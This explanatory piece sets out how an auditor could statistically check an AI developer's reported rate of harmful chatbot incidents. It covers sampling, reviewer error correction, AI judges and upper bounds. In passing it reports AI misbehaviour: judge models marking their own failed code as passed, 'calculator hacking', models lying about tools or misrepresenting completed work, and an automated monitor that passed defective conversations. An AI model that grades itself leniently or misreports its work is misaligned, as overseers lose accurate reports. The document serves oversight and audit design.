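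Applying the formula separately to obvious and subtle incidents would give the right answer here, but only if the auditor could sort them correctly. Some incidents may also have no chance of being on either list, such as when a user wanted dangerous instructions, got them, and had no reason to complain. If the monitor specializes in weapons and users mostly complain about insults, few incidents will be on both lists and the estimate will instead be too high. False entries on either list also inflate the estimate, so the auditor has to confirm the entries before applying the formula.

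A random sample solves the problem of dependence. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, propose this for places such as retirement communities, where the people who volunteer for disease tests are not typical. Health staff add a small random sample, called an anchor stream, after voluntary testing closes. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) confirms that the standard formula is valid when one of the two lists comes from a simple random sample taken without regard to the other. But Lyles and colleagues recommend a more precise approach, which in its simplest form is

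N = known cases + (new cases in the random sample) / ψ

where ψ is the fraction of the population in the random sample. This matches the audit rule, because known cases count once and only new ones get scaled up.

If the true total were 40,000 incidents, a random sample of 20,000 conversations (1 in 2,000) should contain about 20 incidents, 10 of them missing from the developer's list. Adding the 20,000 listed incidents to an estimated 10 × 2,000 unlisted ones would give 40,000. The standard error of this estimate is 1.6 per 10,000 conversations, compared with 2.2 for an estimate from the random sample alone. The invented audit gets a similar benefit by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately.

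*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) has researchers draw the anchor sample at the end of the follow-up period, so that it is independent of the existing lists. The auditor should also take a fixed copy of the developer's list before drawing the sample, as with the monitor's scores. Otherwise the developer could make its list look complete by adding any incidents in the sample.

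### A public substitute for the log

Outsiders who cannot get the log can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who used ChatGPT for free between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to have them published. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random and regenerated the final reply in each with five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. They used an automated grader to check the new replies for 19 categories of misbehavior, then compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

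Results from a random sample of WildChat can be projected only to WildChat, because today's conversations had no chance of being selected. The comparison with real traffic is therefore the only evidence that the method works. The results were better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. The true rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and the estimates rose roughly in proportion to them, with a correlation of 0.65. Ninety-five percent of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. The estimates also reflected some differences between models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in WildChat tests at about the rate seen in real use, and Williams and colleagues found that WildChat estimates identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time.

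The method failed in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what the model had completed. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

If a WildChat estimate can be off by a factor of 11, an estimate of 5 per 10,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 55 per 10,000. Such an estimate could still reveal a published rate that is wrong by a factor of 100. Sheahan and Carroll also graded both sets of conversations the same way, so their comparison cannot reveal incidents that the grader misses.

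Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because its conversations came from ChatGPT users. They encourage other developers to run the same comparison on their own traffic. If developers published the results, outsiders would at least know how far to trust a WildChat estimate for each company's models.

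## Deciding whether a sampled interaction was an incident

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognize every incident they read and never mistake a harmless conversation for one. The PCAOB similarly says that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk, which includes such mistakes, negligible. But when only a few conversations in 10,000 are incidents, even very rare mistakes by reviewers can outnumber the real incidents.

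### Matching an invoice and judging a conversation

An auditor who matches an invoice to a delivery receipt compares the supplier, the goods and the quantity. If the documents differ, a supervisor will see the same difference, and the supplier can usually settle any doubt. Tired or hurried staff still make mistakes, but a second look catches most of them. The remaining risk can fairly be called "negligible" if the audit firm's quality controls work, but they don't always. When it replaced its quality-control rules, PCAOB (2024) wrote that some firms' systems did not appear to give reasonable assurance of compliance.

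A reviewer of chatbot conversations has a harder task. Under the rule in the invented example, the reviewer must decide whether a reply was specific enough to help someone injure themselves or another person, and there is no supplier to ask. Even experts often disagree on such questions. The clinicians who agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time for OpenAI were judging whether ChatGPT's replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. If each clinician is right with probability a, and they err independently and equally often in both directions, two of them will agree with probability

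a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement at that level then means that each clinician is right 82 to 87 percent of the time.

OpenAI chose these cases to be hard, so we can infer little from the figures about ordinary logs, where most conversations are about recipes or homework and are clearly not incidents. The figures are more relevant to the few conversations that might be incidents, because those tend to be hard to judge.

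A narrower question produces more agreement. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose developer employs several of the researchers. Clinicians read 343 conversations that an automated check had flagged and judged whether the user had expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They agreed on 332, or 97 percent, and a third psychologist settled the other 11. A disagreement rate of 3 percent would still mean 540 disputes among the 18,000 low-score conversations in the invented audit, where the auditor expects about four incidents. The real number of disputes would probably be much lower, since the 3 percent comes only from flagged conversations.

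High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are finding the incidents. Two reviewers who call every conversation harmless will always agree, and if 2 in 10,000 conversations are incidents, they will be right 99.98 percent of the time while missing every incident. The auditor therefore needs separate error rates for incidents and for harmless conversations.

### Correcting the rate for reviewer errors

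**Sensitivity** (Se), also called recall, is the share of real incidents that the reviewer calls incidents. **Specificity** (Sp) is the share of harmless conversations that the reviewer calls harmless, so 1 − Sp is the false-alarm rate. A conversation counts as a real incident if a panel of experts would call it one after carefully applying the written definition, since that judgment is the closest available thing to the truth.

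The next table applies some possible error rates to the simple plan described earlier, in which the auditor reads 12,000 random conversations and accepts the report if no more than six are incidents.

| Reviewer errors | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5 per 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 4.6% |
| Misses 25 percent of incidents | 83% | 21% |
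| 1 false alarm per 10,000 harmless conversations | 42% | 2.3% |
| 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless conversations | 0.1% | Almost zero |

Missing a quarter of the incidents raises the risk of incorrect acceptance from under 5 percent to 21 percent. False alarms hurt the developer instead. A reviewer who is right about 99.9 percent of harmless conversations would still cause almost every accurate report to fail the audit. Writing about Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues likewise point out that when 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all detections false.

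If the auditor knows both error rates, a standard formula can correct for them. Let p be the true incident rate and q the share of conversations that reviewers call incidents. Reviewers correctly flag a share Se of the real incidents and wrongly flag a share 1 − Sp of everything else, so

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)

and solving for p gives

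p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' output.

In the invented audit, suppose reviewers find 4 incidents among the 18,000 conversations from the large low-score stratum, so q is 2.2 per 10,000. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1.8 of the 4 are probably false. If reviewers miss nothing, the corrected rate is 1.2 per 10,000. If their sensitivity is only 75 percent, it is

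(0.000222 + 0.9999 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.9999 − 1) = 0.000163

or 1.6 per 10,000. That is about 6,400 incidents in the stratum, compared with 8,800 before the correction.

The trouble is that the answer depends heavily on a false-alarm rate that the auditor can hardly measure.

| False alarms per 10,000 | False finds expected among the 18,000 | Corrected rate per 10,000, Se = 100% | Corrected rate per 10,000, Se = 75% |
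|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 5.4 | Below zero | Below zero |

To measure the false-alarm rate, the auditor could give reviewers 5,000 conversations known to be harmless. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 61 percent chance that the reviewers will raise no false alarms. That result would also be compatible with a rate as high as 6 in 10,000, which is more than enough to explain all four finds, so the auditor could be wrong to conclude from it that reviewers never raise false alarms.

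The standard error of the measured false-alarm rate would be about 1.4 per 10,000. The sampling error in q, from finding only four incidents, is about 1.1 per 10,000. Uncertainty about specificity is therefore the larger source of error unless the auditor tests reviewers on more than about 8,100 harmless conversations, nearly half as many as the sample contains.

Sensitivity is easier to measure precisely enough. If reviewers catch 75 of 100 known incidents, the 95 percent interval for their sensitivity is about 65 to 83 percent. As sensitivity rises across that interval, with the false-alarm rate held at 1 in 10,000, the corrected rate falls only from 1.9 to 1.5.

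*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about both error rates. It also gives a way to divide the test cases between harmless conversations and known incidents so that the interval is narrower. For the invented stratum, the narrowest interval would require about 140 harmless conversations for every known incident.

Sensitivity matters more where incidents are common. The auditor expects 240 incidents in the sample of 600 flagged conversations. One false alarm in 10,000 would barely change the estimate for that stratum, but missing a quarter of the incidents would lower it from 16,000 to 12,000. The false-alarm rate is also likely to be higher among flagged conversations. Dobi and colleagues report that wrongly labeled content is rarely benign and usually lies close to the policy line, which is the kind of material a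 monitor flags. The auditor should therefore estimate error rates separately for each stratum.

### Errors made by AI judges

A language model used to grade conversations, often called an AI judge, costs far less than human readers. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues cut labeling costs more than tenfold and labeling time about fifteenfold with a language model. But the published error rates of AI judges are much too high for counting rare incidents without human help.

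*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models and settings on conversations between people and AI companions. The models wrongly flagged between 3 and 90 percent of the harmless conversations. GPT-5.4 flagged 26 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9 percent. Newer models may do better, but even a 3 percent rate would mean 540 false alarms in 18,000 harmless conversations.

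The judge in the audit of Ash did better. It graded each conversation four times and flagged those it marked at least three times. Clinicians who did not know its verdicts checked it by reading 600 randomly selected conversations, and they found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6. The judge flagged all 6, plus 5 of the other 594, so only 6 of its 11 flags were right. Stamatis and colleagues accepted extra false alarms because clinicians would review the flags anyway.

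Six cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, and the 95 percent interval runs from 54 to 100 percent. The interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.3 to 1.9 percent. A judge like this with 90 percent sensitivity would flag about 86 per 10,000 conversations in the invented low-score stratum. Correcting that figure with false-alarm rates from within their interval would give a true rate anywhere from zero to about 62 per 10,000, which is too wide a range to test a limit of 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also points out that when Se + Sp − 1 is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the other figures.

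AI judges can also miss most of what goes wrong. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automated check on an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of test conversations, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems that people had confirmed. In another batch, it passed all 100 conversations, while people found 23 defects. Problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, were easier to catch than those that depended on earlier messages, such as a wrong item in the cart.

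These misses came mainly from the monitor's scoring form and verdict rule, not from its language model. In a set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the form had no category for most of them, and the final pass-or-fail verdict did not use the scores. An auditor should test the monitor's final count, because testing only the model would miss this kind of fault. The correction can't repair this fault either. If a monitor never flags anything, q and Se are both 0 and Sp is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0.

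A developer's own model may be an especially unreliable judge of the developer's logs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models that gave yes-or-no verdicts on written criteria, much as an incident reviewer does. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works, most of the models were more likely to mark a failed test as passed if they had written the code. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this error on its own code as on code from unrelated models, even though 97 percent of its verdicts were correct overall.

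How much judges favor their own output varies a lot. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own output. On medical conversations, GPT-5 was about 1.5 times as likely to be too generous to itself, while the two Llama models were harder on themselves than on others. Criteria about emergency referrals were more vulnerable to this bias, as were criteria that describe bad behavior rather than good. Incident audits may therefore be vulnerable too, because incident definitions describe bad behavior.

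Hiding which model wrote a reply removed only about 8 percent of the bias in another medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). A panel of judges from several companies helps more, though Pombal and colleagues found that it left some bias. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark graded by three models, weighting the judges equally led to the same conclusions as giving some more weight, but the equally weighted grades agreed less well with human annotators.

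Self-preference also makes it risky to use a judge's error rate measured on other companies' systems. If a judge misses 10 percent of incidents in other companies' logs but 15 percent in its own developer's, correcting the developer's incident rate with the 10 percent figure will leave it too low. The auditor has to measure the judge's errors on the system under audit.

Error rates that differ between parts of a log can also create false trends. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared AI judges with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku flagged 12 percent of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51 percent of those that used it four or more times. Because deeper replies address other people more often, toxicity seemed to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, although the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. The standard correction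 increased the false rise to 2.02 points because it subtracts the same amount everywhere and then magnifies the remaining differences.

Haiku did not have this bias in conversations with chatbots, but it could have other biases there. A developer that compares incident rates between products or months needs to show that its judge errs equally often in each.

### Reducing the errors

An auditor can have two people read every conversation independently and a third settle disagreements. If each reader has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and errs independently, false alarms practically disappear. Sensitivity rises from 75 to 84 percent if the third reader is no better than the others, and to 94 percent if the third is an expert who is always right. Double reading adds 900 hours in the large stratum alone, and it works less well if the readers make the same mistakes. For example, if a quarter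 of incidents are of a kind no reader recognizes, sensitivity will stay at 75 percent no matter how many people read each conversation.

**Expert adjudication** takes much less time because experts re-read only the conversations that reviewers called incidents, about 260 in the whole invented sample. Two experts spending ten minutes each on each conversation would need about 87 hours in total. This solves the specificity problem more directly than the correction does, because the experts identify which of the four finds are false, while the correction gives only an estimate of how many are false. If the experts reject two, the rate in the stratum is 1.1 per 10,000, or 1.5 after allowing for 75 percent sensitivity.

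Having experts re-read only the conversations that reviewers flagged as incidents can only lower the count, which favors the developer. The auditor therefore needs a separate check for missed incidents, and should mix the flagged conversations with other borderline ones so that the experts don't know which are which. Pinterest uses expert review more selectively. When a measured rate jumps, its staff rerun the labeling and send experts the few detections that most affect the estimate before accepting the change.

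The auditor can check for missed incidents by **seeding**, or secretly adding known incidents to the conversations that reviewers read. A hundred seeded incidents take about five hours to read and are enough to estimate sensitivity roughly, as shown above. They have to resemble the incidents in the log, which is difficult. The monitor caught the incidents on the developer's list, so these may be easier for reviewers to spot than the ones it missed. Seeding also makes incidents about 25 times as common among the 18,000 conversations, which may keep reviewers unusually alert.

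An AI judge can help if people check part of its work. In **two-phase sampling**, the judge grades a large number of conversations and people then read a random sample of them. **Prediction-powered inference** combines the results with the same formula as the SNAP reviews, y′ = y + b(X − x), but fixes b at 1. Here X is the judge's incident rate in the large set, and x and y are the judge's rate and the human rate in the conversations that people read. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, and that with large samples it varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. But it treats the human verdicts as the truth, so it doesn't correct human mistakes.

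Using the judge can also make the estimate less precise than human verdicts alone. Suppose the judge grades the whole low-score stratum, with 90 percent sensitivity and the 0.84 percent false-alarm rate from the audit of Ash, and people read 18,000 random conversations. At a true rate of 2 per 10,000, the standard error is 6.8 per 10,000, compared with 1.1 from the human verdicts alone. The judge's false alarms add far more noise than its correct flags remove. The judge would help only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1.8 per 10,000, which is 90 percent of the incident rate.

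A variant called PPI++ avoids this by choosing the b that makes the estimate most precise. Here the best value is about 0.02, so PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight and reduces the variance by only 2 percent.

The auditor can gain much more by using the judge's verdicts to choose which conversations people read, as with the monitor's scores earlier. The judge would flag about 340,000 of the 39.56 million conversations. Under the optimal allocation, people read about 3,900 of these and 14,100 of the rest, which gives a standard error of 0.42 per 10,000. A simple random sample of the stratum would need about 110,000 conversations to be as precise.

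That figure is somewhat too favorable, because people would probably find no incidents among the 14,100 unflagged conversations. Even if the judge had missed about 8,300 incidents, there would be a 5 percent chance of finding none in that sample. Standard confidence intervals are unreliable when incidents are this rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which proposes another way to combine model predictions with human labels, reports that its intervals missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events. In simulated audits by Yue and Vance, PPI++ intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 55 percent of the time in the worst case.

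The hypothetical audit would probably make the best use of time by having experts adjudicate every suspected incident that reviewers find and by planting about 100 incidents among the conversations. Together these steps take less than a tenth of the time needed to read the whole sample twice. An AI judge would also be useful if it came from a company other than the developer and only helped decide which conversations people read.

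## Projecting the incidents found and comparing them with the report

Reviewers in the invented audit have read all 20,000 sampled conversations and found 258 incidents. Suppose all their labels are correct. The auditor still has to turn those 258 incidents into an estimate for 40 million conversations and decide whether it supports the developer's reported rate of 5 per 10,000.

### Projecting each stratum

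Paragraph .26 of AS 2315 sets out the order of work. The auditor projects the errors in the sample to the items it came from, adds any errors found in items examined in full, compares the total with the tolerable amount, and considers sampling risk. In a footnote, PCAOB tells auditors who have divided the items into groups to project each group separately and sum the results. For incidents, this gives

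estimated total = N₁ × x₁/n₁ + N₂ × x₂/n₂ + … + F

where N is the number of conversations in a stratum, n the number read, x the number of incidents found, and F the number of incidents in conversations examined in full.

| Stratum | Conversations | Read | Incidents found | Projected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,000 | 600 | 240 | 16,000 |
| High score, not flagged | 400,000 | 1,400 | 14 | 4,000 |
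| All others | 39,560,000 | 18,000 | 4 | 8,791 |
| Total | 40,000,000 | 20,000 | 258 | 28,791 |

The total of about 28,800 incidents is a rate of 7.2 per 10,000 conversations. Projecting from the sample as a whole, which had 258 incidents in 20,000 conversations, would greatly overstate the total, at 516,000.

The invented auditor examined no group of conversations in full, so F is zero. If the auditor had read all 150 conversations that the developer passed on to the police and found 60 incidents, F would be 60, with no scaling up. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), written for the national bodies that check spending from EU regional funds, gives an example that combines a full examination with samples. Auditors examined the eight largest projects in full and found €2,975 of errors. Samples from two groups of smaller projects gave projections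 of about €2,505,000 and €173,000. The total, almost all of it from the projections, was €2.68 million, which exceeded the limit of €2.48 million.

One accounting firm told Christensen and colleagues that its teams occasionally fail to project a minor error because they don't realize how large the projected error could be. Similarly, four incidents in 18,000 conversations account for almost a third of the estimated total here, even though they look trivial.

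The estimate is 44 percent above the 20,000 incidents that the developer reported. The flagged conversations seem to contain only about 16,000 real incidents, so at least 4,000 entries on the developer's list are probably false. The developer also missed about 12,800 incidents in the unflagged conversations.

The estimate of 28,800 is still below the tolerable 40,000. In PCAOB's example, the projected error is $10,000 and the tolerable error is $50,000, and the auditor can be reasonably assured that the true error is within the limit. If the projection is close to the limit, the risk that the true error exceeds it may be too high. PCAOB does not define "close", so the auditor has to judge whether 72 percent of the limit is too close. Under guidance in FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), another warning sign is a projection above the figure the auditor expected when planning the sample.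 The projection here is slightly above the expected 27,900. An auditor who sampled at random can replace these judgments with a calculation.

### The upper bound

Most of the uncertainty comes from the four incidents in the largest stratum. At a 5 percent risk, the upper limit for four finds is 9.15, and each find represents 2,198 conversations, so that stratum could contain about 20,100 incidents. Adding the estimates for the other two strata gives

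16,000 + 4,000 + 20,100 = 40,100

or 10.03 per 10,000. This is just over the tolerable 40,000, so the auditor cannot accept the reported figure.

The report failed by a very small margin. If the log contained exactly 40,000 incidents, 20,000 of them in the largest stratum, 5.2 percent of samples would include four or fewer incidents from that stratum. With three finds, the upper bound would have been about 37,000 and the report would have passed. The planned sample was also too small to pass such a report reliably. Even if every planning rate had been exactly right, the auditor would have found three or fewer incidents in the largest stratum only 52 percent of the time.

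A total of 40,100 is also too low for a full upper bound, because it is calculated as if the estimates for the flagged and high-score strata were exact. The next table shows the results of several methods for the same sample.

| Method | Upper bound | Per 10,000 | Reliability at a stated 5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 36,300 | 9.1 | Real risk is about 10 percent here |
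| Exact limit for the largest stratum only | 40,100 | 10.0 | Ignores sampling error in the other two |
| Exact limits combined by simulation | 40,700 | 10.2 | Approximate |
| Stringer bound | 42,400 | 10.6 | Usually cautious |
| Separate exact limits, added together | 48,600 | 12.1 | Guaranteed, but very cautious |

The textbook method, the normal approximation, adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, and an auditor using it would have accepted the report. It fails because the auditor has to calculate the standard error from the incidents found. With four finds, the standard error of the count appears to be √4, or 2. If the stratum really contained 20,000 incidents, the sample should include about nine, with a standard error of 3. A sample that happens to contain too few incidents therefore gives an estimate that is too low and looks more precise than it is.

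Adding separate exact limits is the simplest method with a guarantee. The auditor divides the 5 percent risk equally among the three strata, finds each stratum's upper limit at a risk of 1.67 percent, and adds the limits. The result is high because it assumes that the sample happened to understate incidents in all three strata at once. A simulation avoids this by drawing many plausible values for each stratum from its exact limits, adding them across strata, and taking the value that 95 percent of the sums fall below. A statistician could also search by computer for the highest total that is consistent with the sample under any combination of stratum rates.

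The **Stringer bound** comes from financial auditing, and *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) lists Stringer's estimators among the field's standard methods.

The European Commission's *Guidance on treatment of errors disclosed in the annual control reports* (2011) gives an example in which the upper limit on the error, €13,750, is the sum of three parts. The projected error is €1,000. The "basic precision", which would apply even if the sample contained no errors, is 3 times the sampling interval of €4,000, or €12,000. An extra allowance for the one error found is €750. To use this bound for incidents, the auditor ranks the incidents found by how many conversations each represents. The parts are then about 28,800 for the projection, 6,600 for the basic precision and 7,000 for the extra allowance.

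Shekhar and colleagues offer a betting method instead. In a simplified version, the auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the largest stratum contains 20,000 incidents, or p₀ = 5.06 per 10,000. The auditor sets the stakes using the planning rate, p₁ = 2 per 10,000. Each harmless conversation multiplies the money by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), or 1.0003, and each incident multiplies it by p₁/p₀, or 0.40. After 17,996 harmless conversations and four incidents, the auditor has about $6. Rejecting the claim at a 5 percent risk requires $20, so this method doesn't support the report either.

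The choice of method can decide the verdict when the result is this close, so the auditor should name the method in the plan, before anyone knows which one would favor the developer.

Failing to show that the rate is below 10 does not show that it is above 10. The Commission's 2011 guidance makes this mistake. In its example, the tolerable error is €5,000 and the best estimate of the real error is €1,000, but the guidance concludes that the real error exceeds the tolerable one because the upper limit is €13,750. In the invented audit, the true rate is more likely to be below 10 than above it.

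The evidence that the developer undercounted is stronger. The simulation gives a lower limit of about 22,500 incidents, or 5.6 per 10,000, which is above the reported 20,000. The most cautious method gives a lower limit of about 18,400, which is below the reported figure, so the auditor can call an undercount likely but not certain.

### Anomalies and bugs that have been fixed

The developer now has a strong reason to dispute individual incidents, since removing one of the four would turn a failure into a pass. Suppose it traces one to a faulty update that switched off a safety filter. Engineers fixed the bug in week nine, and the developer asks the auditor to leave the incident out.

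ISA 530 lets the auditor leave an error out of the projection only if it is an anomaly, which the FRC's edition defines as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of errors in the population. Paragraph 13 limits anomalies to "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must perform additional procedures to obtain a high degree of certainty that the error does not affect the rest of the population. Unless the company has corrected the anomaly, the auditor still adds its amount to the total.

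The fix does not meet this test because the published rate covers the whole quarter, including the eight weeks before engineers repaired the filter, and the incident happened during those weeks. The fix may be a good reason to expect a lower rate next quarter.

A random sample is unlikely to include a freak event, so finding an incident caused by the bug weakens any argument from the developer that the bug was one. If the bug had caused only one incident in the largest stratum, the chance of drawing it would have been 1 in 2,198. The bug would have had to cause about 110 incidents for the sample to have a 5 percent chance of including one.

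An unusual cause also doesn't make an incident unrepresentative. Suppose a different bug caused each of the roughly 8,800 incidents in the stratum. The sample would still contain about four incidents, and the developer could truthfully say that each had a cause found nowhere else in the log. If the auditor excluded them all, the projection for the stratum would fall to zero.

An incident in one of the 300 test conversations that the auditor ran to check the log would be a more convincing anomaly, because the auditor has a complete list of these conversations and can show that no ordinary user was involved.

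Accounting firms differ on how readily they accept such arguments. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that it prohibits treating errors as anomalies. Another said that its teams treat errors this way in less than half of the tests of details that use sampling, and that they don't have to consult anyone outside the team. An AI auditor should prohibit the practice, because one incident found in the sample can represent 2,198 incidents in the projection.

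### Systemic errors in audits of EU funds

In 2011 the European Commission complained that many national auditors had labeled errors anomalous in their 2010 reports, which made their projected error rates too low. Its *Updated Guidance for Member States on treatment of errors* (2015) restricts the label to "extremely rare, well-motivated circumstances". The Commission's guidance for the 2014–2020 funding period (2018) distinguishes types of error. Interact's *Roadmap for the assurance package* (2023) lists a July 2023 note on the subject for the current period.

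| Type of error | Meaning | Treatment in the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Neither systemic nor anomalous | Project it |
| Systemic, full extent established | Recurs in well-defined, similar circumstances, usually because a control is weak | Add the actual amount once |
| Systemic, extent only partly established | As above | Project it as if it were random |
| Anomalous | Demonstrably unrepresentative | Add its own amount, unless already corrected |
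| Known | Found outside the sample, in the same project as a sampled error | Project the sampled error, but do not add the known one |

The faulty update looks like a systemic error. Suppose it affected 3,000 conversations, all in the largest stratum, according to server records. The auditor reads them all in 150 hours and finds 600 incidents. Under the Commission's rule, the auditor would replace the sampled incident, which represents about 2,200 incidents, with the 600 found. The estimated total would fall to about 27,200 and the upper bound to about 37,600, so the report would pass.

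This treatment is too generous when the cause is small. A bug that produces 600 incidents in this stratum has only about a 24 percent chance of appearing in the sample, so the sample would miss about three out of four such bugs. When one does appear, its weight of 2,198 also accounts for the bugs that the sample missed. If the auditor replaces that weight with an exact count every time a bug appears, the estimate omits the missed bugs. The method works better for a cause with, say, 10,000 incidents, because the sample would almost certainly include some of them.

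It is safer to treat the bug the way the Commission came to treat known errors. In 2011 the Commission handled them like systemic errors, but by 2015 it had auditors project the sampled error as usual, because tracing an error through one project does not show whether other projects are affected. The hypothetical auditor likewise keeps all four incidents in the projection and uses the list of 3,000 conversations to understand the cause.

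Under the Commission's approach, national auditors also report two error rates: the total rate before any corrections resulting from their audit, and the residual rate after them. The residual rate makes sense for EU funds because a government can withdraw ineligible spending from its claim, whereas a developer that corrects its published count cannot undo an incident a user has already experienced.

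### Extending the sample

When the estimate is below the tolerable limit but the upper bound is above it, government auditors have three options under the international guidelines that the Commission cites. They can test more items, look for other evidence, or ask the organization to investigate the errors and adjust its figures.

After such a narrow failure, the hypothetical auditor could read about 110 more conversations from the largest stratum in less than six hours. If they contained no incidents, the upper bound would fall to 40,000. But an auditor willing to extend the sample after finding four incidents would probably also extend it after finding five or six, and stop as soon as the result was favorable.

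Suppose the true total is 40,000 and the auditor keeps reading until the upper bound falls to that level, giving up if the sample from the largest stratum doubles to 36,000 first. At each point, the calculation appears to carry a 5 percent risk of incorrect acceptance. But the overall risk is about 11 percent, because a lucky run of harmless conversations at any point ends the audit, while an unlucky run only leads to more reading. A later stopping point would raise the risk further.

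Common audit practice makes little allowance for the risk added by extending a sample after seeing its results. In its 2017 guidance, the European Commission describes a sample of 60 projects with an estimated error rate of 1.5 percent and an upper limit of 2.4 percent, which is above the 2 percent allowed. The auditor draws 18 more projects, pools all 78, and applies the usual formulas again. Two firms told Christensen and colleagues that they may double a sample after finding a deviation in a control test, and accept the control if the new items contain none. With samples of 60, this raises the risk of accepting a control with a deviation rate of 5 percent, the tolerable rate, from 4.6 to 5.3 percent if the firm extends the sample only after a single deviation, and to 9 percent if it does so after any number. Another firm typically doesn't expand its samples, because it expects to find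 more deviations.

The Commission also lets auditors recalculate the confidence level after seeing the result. In one example, a population fails at 90 percent confidence but passes at 84.4 percent. The lower level is acceptable if the auditor's assessment of the control system would have justified it. In the invented audit, lowering the confidence level from 95 to 94.8 percent would be enough to pass, if the other two strata stayed at their estimates. Although this change is small, the confidence level does not limit the risk if auditors lower it whenever a result narrowly fails.

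Election auditors often have to count more ballots when the first sample is inconclusive, so they have developed better methods. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) explains how enlarging the sample when errors turn up can guarantee any desired level of confidence in the outcome. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes two ways to analyze a sample that grows in stages. At each stage, the auditor can treat all the data so far as one sample, or take the errors found in earlier stages as given.

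The invented auditor could have written a similar rule into the plan:

- Read 18,000 conversations from the largest stratum, and accept the report if they contain three or fewer incidents.
- Otherwise, read another 18,000 and accept if all 36,000 contain ten or fewer.

With the other two strata at their estimates, the combined risk of incorrect acceptance is about 4 percent. If the planning rates are right, the report passes 90 percent of the time, up from 52 percent without the second stage. The second stage takes 900 hours, but the auditor needs it only about half the time.

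The betting method is even more flexible. An auditor who had chosen it in advance could keep sampling from $6 and stop on reaching $20, without increasing the 5 percent risk. If the true rate in the stratum were 2 per 10,000, this would take about 10,000 more conversations on average. The invented plan contained neither rule, so the sample stays at 20,000 and the reported rate remains unsupported.

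### Investigating causes and correcting the figure

The auditor next investigates what caused the incidents. The 18 in unflagged conversations matter most, because the developer's monitor missed them. If most of the 14 high-score incidents fell just below the flagging threshold, the developer could lower it. If the other four involved requests disguised as fiction, the monitor may need retraining. Incidents that share a cause also affect how the auditor calculates the upper bound.

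The cause may change how far the auditor trusts the developer. The PCAOB notes that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader review than discovering a mistake. If someone raised the flagging threshold shortly before the quarter began in order to reduce the count, the auditor should doubt the developer's other records too, including the scores used to form the strata.

The auditor can then ask the developer for a corrected figure. The sample supports an estimate of about 7 per 10,000, with simulated bounds of 5.6 and 10.2. The developer may prefer the smallest correction that lets it pass. Because the auditor set the tolerable rate at twice the reported rate, restating the reported rate as 5.2 would raise the tolerable rate to 10.4, above the simulation's upper bound. The sample would then appear to support 5.2, even though it is evidence that 5.2 is too low. The auditor should keep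 the tolerable rate at 10 and ask the developer to report the best estimate.

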